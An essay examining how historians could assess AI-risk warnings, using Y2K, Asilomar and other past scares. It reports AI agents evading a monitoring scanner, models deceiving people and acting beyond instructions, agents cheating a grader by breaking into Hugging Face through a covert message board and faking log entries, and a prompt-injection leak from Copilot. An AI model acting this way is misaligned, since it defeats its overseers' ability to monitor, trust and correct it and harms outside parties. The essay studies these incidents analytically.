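Philosophers disagree about what the survivors may conclude. Some think that survivors can learn nothing about the danger from having survived, since they could not have observed anything else. Others treat survival as ordinary evidence for the safer history. Even on that view, ten separate escapes favour the safer history by only 0.999 to 0.35, or a little under three to one.

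This does not excuse every failed prediction. Many people would have lived through Ehrlich's famines or a collapse of the banks in January 2000, so the absence of those disasters is evidence. A dangerous technology would also probably cause smaller disasters and near misses first, which survivors can count.

### What a count could and couldn't settle

Even a perfectly measured false-alarm rate would not tell anyone whether to act on a warning. The swine flu programme cost about $225 million, including roughly $100 million for the lawsuits that followed. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above

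225 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 6 percent

If the vaccination program could have prevented only half the loss, the break-even probability is 12 percent. An official could therefore have been right to act even if nearly nine in ten such alarms were false. This calculation leaves out deaths from both the vaccine and the flu, including the 33,000 from the 1968 flu. Hansen and Tickner themselves doubt, even with hindsight, that Ford's decision was wrong. With AI, people disagree about how much harm caution would do as well as how large the danger is. Pessimists Archive argues that slowing AI down would kill people whom new drugs could have saved.

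Some people who worry about AI have asked for a proper dataset of past predictions of catastrophe. They want it to record, for example, whether a technology's builders were among those who warned about it, and whether the argument could have survived criticism at the time. Alexander suspects that a fair comparison of panics with ignored dangers may be impossible in principle, though Mazur managed a small one for health scares. The dataset could follow his method and include every warning that some source recorded in a given period, whatever came of it. Averted harm would be the hardest item to record.

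## Which ways of writing history carry over to AI risk

Some writers on AI argue from one past warning instead of a list of them. They mostly use Y2K as a success to copy, and Asilomar as either a model or a cautionary example.

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, builds on Thomas's lecture. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Its author, who works on programming tools, gives humanity a failing grade for its response to Covid-19 and hopes that preventing an AI disaster will go more like Y2K. The post suggests three reasons Y2K went better: the problem had a definite end date, no new variants of the bug appeared after the repairs, and anyone could test an unrepaired system by changing its clock. One commenter thought this test must have been decisive. Another pointed out that companies had about three years to budget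 for the work, and that each system took only days or weeks.

These explain well why people could manage Y2K, but hardly any of them applies to AI, so the post gives better reasons to expect trouble with AI than to expect the same success. It also agrees with Thomas that the repairs were needed. A reader who had started with Quiggin could draw nearly the opposite lesson from Y2K, that most repairs can wait until something breaks.

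In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, brought more than 100 researchers and others to Asilomar to discuss AI. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. The meeting shared little with the 1975 meeting except its location, which invited the comparison. The biologists had paused certain experiments before they met, and they left with precautions that soon became NIH rules. The AI researchers hadn't paused any work, and their principles were broad aims, such as avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, that each laboratory could decide how to apply.

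The historian Luis Campos, who organised a summit at Asilomar in 2025, wrote a 2026 essay in *Science* about the hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign there reading "No recombination without representation!" Campos asks who has the standing to shape a powerful technology, and expects readers to think of AI. His question is easier to apply to AI than a verdict on Asilomar, because it doesn't depend on whether the bacteria were dangerous. Cambridge's answer is harder to apply, because the city could stop Harvard from building a laboratory within its borders, but few cities have similar power over an AI system that reaches people through the internet.

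### How AI differs from the four cases

The Y2K warnings were tied to a specific date, and Paul Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s. Most warnings about AI give neither a date nor a decade, so there will be no set time when everyone can check whether they came true.

"AI risk" also covers many hazards, including cyberattacks, engineered diseases and systems that escape human control. Even one company can define the worst of them in more than one way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet European law, and the document says that the company's other safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Companies' policies also differ from one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular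 fields of use instead of looking only at catastrophes. A historian would therefore have to judge each warning separately, just as embedded chips and bank software need separate verdicts for Y2K.

Many of the warnings come from companies that build the systems. In a policy statement, OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution", and promises to work towards international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. The closest precedent is recombinant DNA, where Berg warned about experiments of a kind he had planned himself, though he was not selling anything. Historians usually trust people more when they speak against their own interest. It is hard to tell whether the companies are doing so, because calling a product dangerous may drive customers away or make the product look impressive.

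The evidence also changes quickly. Nuclear winter research went quiet for more than a decade before researchers revived it with new climate models. OpenAI published the safety tests for one model on 3 September 2026 and shelved its successor on 28 September. A claim about how AI systems behave needs a date and the name of a model so that readers can check it later.

Finally, nobody knows how AI risk will turn out. That makes the warnings harder to judge, but it also lets historians collect evidence that isn't shaped by hindsight. Anderson's survey of his university is so useful because he published it three weeks before the New Year, when he couldn't yet know what would happen.

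| Approach | Sources it would need for AI | Do they exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair records | Test results and incident logs from before and after a fix | Yes, but companies choose what to publish |
| Comparing prepared and unprepared | Incident counts, and how much each company used its systems | Policies are public, most counts are not |
| Controversy history | Letters, drafts, minutes and interviews | Mostly inside companies, though the people are alive |
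| Rerunning models | The old AI systems and the settings in which they acted | Partly, under the companies' control |
| Memory against archive | Messages and transcripts made at the time | Very rich for one incident |
| Forecast scoring | Dated forecasts with probabilities | Many about abilities, few about catastrophe |
| Harms of the remedy | Records of who paid for caution | Company costs only, for the most part |

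### Repair records and a model nobody released

OpenAI has published something close to a repair record for a model that works on long tasks. The model got around a scanner meant to check its actions, and its comments to the user and written reasoning openly described this. Each step looked acceptable on its own. The company stopped using the model internally, rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions, and turned the incidents into tests. Like Chrysler's clock test, the record is good evidence that a fault existed before anyone repaired it. It doesn't show how much damage the model would have done, and OpenAI chose which incidents to disclose.

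GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the explanation given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The danger was apparently tied to an improvement that customers would have wanted.

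If OpenAI's later models cause no serious harm, people who trust Jain will say that the tests worked. Others will say that GPT-6.1 would have been harmless too, or that the company wanted attention. Neither side will have evidence from public use, because the model was never released. This is the same prevention paradox that followed Y2K, except that here it started with the announcement. The next day, Jackson (2026) predicted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that people would call the decision a way to excite investors. He thought that explanation unlikely, since investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety, some users were promising to switch to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference.

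Jackson's reasons suggest that the decision was a sacrifice and therefore sincere, but they aren't evidence that the model was dangerous, because a company can sacrifice a lot for a needless precaution. The timing allows another explanation. Beaumont reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, while their companies were under pressure to answer for misuse of their models. A historian would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI mentioned that meeting when making the decision.

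Journalists disagreed about what had happened. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model, while Jackson wrote that the company was scrapping it. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the faults. If one of those versions does serious harm, a historian who had written that the danger was averted would have to correct the account to say it was only postponed.

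The most useful record would be one that shows when OpenAI set the bar that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. If the staff wrote it down before the tests, they followed a rule. If they settled on it after seeing the results, there was more room for commercial or political reasons. The historian would also need:

- the full results, and the results of the same tests on models that OpenAI did release;
- transcripts of the failures, so that someone else could judge how serious they were;
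- minutes and messages from the people who decided;
- logs of anything the model did inside the company;
- the model itself.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company keeps models in closed test environments during research, tests their alignment before its staff use them, and adds protections before release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Historians would need other sources to learn how the company applied this procedure in September.

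Shelving a model may also leave fewer public records than releasing one, because companies normally publish test reports when they release something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the earlier model that OpenAI did release, has more than 70 pages of tests by the company and outsiders. The cases in which caution mattered most could therefore be the worst documented.

The released model offers a partial way around the paradox. Jackson mentions a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, for example. The released and the shelved model thus had faults of the same general kind, and only one of them was in wide use. A historian could compare the two:

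harm averted = incidents from the released model × (shelved model's failure rate ÷ released model's failure rate) − incidents from whatever people used instead

With invented numbers, suppose the released model fails 2 percent of the tests and causes 10 serious incidents in a year, while the shelved one fails 6 percent. If customers simply keep using the released model, the result is

10 × (6 ÷ 2) − 10 = 20

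The last term is easy to forget. Without it, the shelving would get credit for preventing 30 incidents, though 10 happened anyway.

The calculation assumes that people would have used both models for the same work, and that incidents rise in step with test failures. The second assumption is doubtful because an AI model, unlike Chrysler's time clocks, may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testers, still found the results worrying, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

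### A break-in with a large archive

Nobody prevented the harm in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. The break-in began when agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages on a server meant for software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

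These records quickly changed what people thought about the number of attackers and their motive. People had earlier believed there were one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before METR had seen the records, described the agents' goal as stealing the solutions. METR concluded from the messages and transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

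The agents had worked out the answers within hours. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find a way past this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack. Nobody could have learned this from the damage at Hugging Face, or from the memories of OpenAI's staff, who had not been watching.

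News stories can blur details that a good archive records clearly. The Washington Examiner writes that the agents attacked over a six-day period, but METR reports that the attack started on 11 July and wound down the next day. Six days is about the length of the whole period METR studied.

The archive has weaknesses that historians of the older cases never faced. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and only six days on OpenAI's premises, so its three investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 percent of the attackers. They made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that some of its own agents had lied.

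The attackers had also tampered with the record. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contain faked entries that show an agent running one command when it actually ran another. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but a good fake would be harder to find. By contrast, nobody at the 1976 Bethesda meeting could alter the transcript while the meeting was still going on.

OpenAI controlled much of METR's access. It chose the dates covered, which left out the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could remove anything not already public, and it let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future,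 and that this affected some wording decisions. A historian should read the rest of the report with that unusually frank admission in mind.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong copy of the report, praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its key findings.

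One of METR's investigators wrote a personal account in the same week, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. The account is valuable to a historian because its author could not know whether something much worse would happen, and so whether the warning would later look prophetic or overwrought. Berg and Singer, by contrast, wrote their best-known defence of Asilomar twenty years after the meeting, when they knew that the research had a good safety record.

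The break-in shows what some unrepaired systems did, which is one of the questions Y2K left open. It is still weak evidence about catastrophe, because the agents were trying to get a passing grade and most of them stopped when their runs ended.

### Running the old model again

Historians of AI may be able to test counterfactuals more directly than anyone could for Y2K or Asilomar. Climate modellers can simulate the smoke over a burning city, but they can't burn the city again to see whose simulation was right. If a company keeps an AI model and the setting in which it acted, researchers can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and change one thing. They could, for example, replace the impossible exercises with possible ones and count how many agents still cheat.

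METR has asked for this kind of access. According to The Decoder, it wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It also wants companies to retrain a model without parts of that data, to find out where the behaviour came from. But METR could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, and the evidence survives as long as nobody deletes the file or loses the key.

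A rerun would say how that model behaved in that setting. It would not say how a more capable one will behave.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) has a more modest list of what companies should keep for investigators: logs of an agent's actions, documents about the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The paper takes aviation and health care as models because both record near misses as well as accidents. It also describes a near miss in AI, in which testers used hidden instructions in an email to get Microsoft's Copilot assistant to reveal a user's private information. Near misses are the best remedy found so far for the prevention paradox, because they provide evidence of a hazard without a disaster.

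### Comparing companies

A comparison like Quiggin's looks possible for AI, since METR listed nine developers whose policies in 2025 called for extra precautions once a model reached certain levels of ability. But these policies are only promises, and OpenAI's agents escaped even though it was one of the nine.

Counting incidents would be better, though the counts depend on who looks for them. METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal information. A developer that took no part may have had fewer such cases or may just not have checked. The senators who investigated Y2K had the same problem interpreting reports of no incidents from 32 countries.

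Rates matter as well. The research model supplied about 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 percent, but these shares mean little without each model's share of all the agents that OpenAI had launched. The research model looks far more dangerous, but if it also made up 95 percent of the agents launched, the two models were equally likely to join the attack.

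A deeper problem is that the harm from AI doesn't stay with the people who were careless. A trucking firm that ignored Y2K lost access to its own accounts, whereas failures at OpenAI harmed Hugging Face. If one careless developer can harm everyone, careful developers will be hit just as hard, and comparing the two groups will show no benefit from care even if care matters a great deal. For now, this approach can compare how often different systems misbehave, but it can't show which company's caution protects the world.

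Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these difficulties. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) recommends assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at its release. A few years of such assessments would show whether misbehaviour fell after a new safeguard, if the assessors kept some of the same tests.

### Interests, forecasts and costs

A historian of the AI risk controversy can start now, while the participants are alive and their memories are fresh. The historian could write to them, as Martin did about nuclear winter, or record interviews, as Weiner did about recombinant DNA, though Leber warns that the choice of interviews shapes later histories. Private papers will be harder to get. Merchant could read what demographers wrote to each other about Ehrlich, but the equivalent for AI is in company messaging systems that outsiders may never see.

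Historians using this approach can already show how people use the incidents, though not how dangerous the models are. Jackson used the shelving of GPT-6.1 to argue that governments, not companies, should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A reader replied that only OpenAI could decide, because it had made the model. This is close to the argument in Cambridge in 1976. Symmetry would require historians to examine the interests of people who call the danger imaginary as well.

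Forecast scoring works well for AI over short periods. The GPT-6 Astra System Card includes forecasts of misbehaviour, which OpenAI made by simulating how its staff would use the model, and the company could check them against what happened within weeks. Forecasts of rare disasters take far longer. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent a year and another at 10 percent. Each quiet year favours the first by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. To reach odds of ten to one, we would need

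1.1ⁿ = 10, so *n* ≈ 24 quiet years

By then the systems would have changed so much that the yearly chance of catastrophe would surely have changed too. Scoring forecasts can identify people who are good at predicting what AI will be able to do next year, but it will take decades to show much about who was right on catastrophe, if it ever does.

The downsides of caution are easier to study, at least for companies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, justifies stronger safeguards by citing the break-in and early signs that the upcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The new monitoring requires about 20 percent more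 computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI chose these burdens and has the resources to measure them. The history of population control suggests looking for people who were burdened by precautions without being asked. For AI, they might include patients who wait longer for a drug that a delayed model would have helped to find, or small organisations that can't use a restricted model to look for security flaws in their own software. They will leave few traces in a company's files, much as the people in India's sterilisation camps left few in Robertson's sources. Historians can start looking for them without knowing whether AI would have caused a catastrophe.

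### Borrowing a method without its verdict

A critic could object that comparing AI risk with past warnings is itself an analogy, and that people who accept an analogy also accept a judgment about the earlier case. Listeners who hear AI safety called "another Y2K" will take it as a prediction that the work will succeed or that it is a waste of money, depending on what they already believe about Y2K. "Another Asilomar" can likewise mean that scientists behaved responsibly or that they kept the public out.

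The objection is right about slogans, but people can reuse a method without accepting the conclusion someone else reached with it. Anderson asked what his university's equipment would do if nobody repaired it. Someone can ask the same about each AI system without accepting his view of the Y2K effort, and may well get a different answer.

Each method has its own bias, though. Repairers write down the faults they find, so a history based on their records tends to make the warning look justified. A historian who studies a controversy will find interests on every side, which tends to make the warning look political. Scoring predictions is hardest on people like Ehrlich who gave dates, while those who were vague escape blame.

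These biases are at least familiar, and they don't all favor the same conclusion. OpenAI's test results for GPT-6.1 Astra would probably support the company's account, while its meeting minutes might reveal other motives. If outsiders could run the stored model and found the same deception, the company's motives would matter much less.
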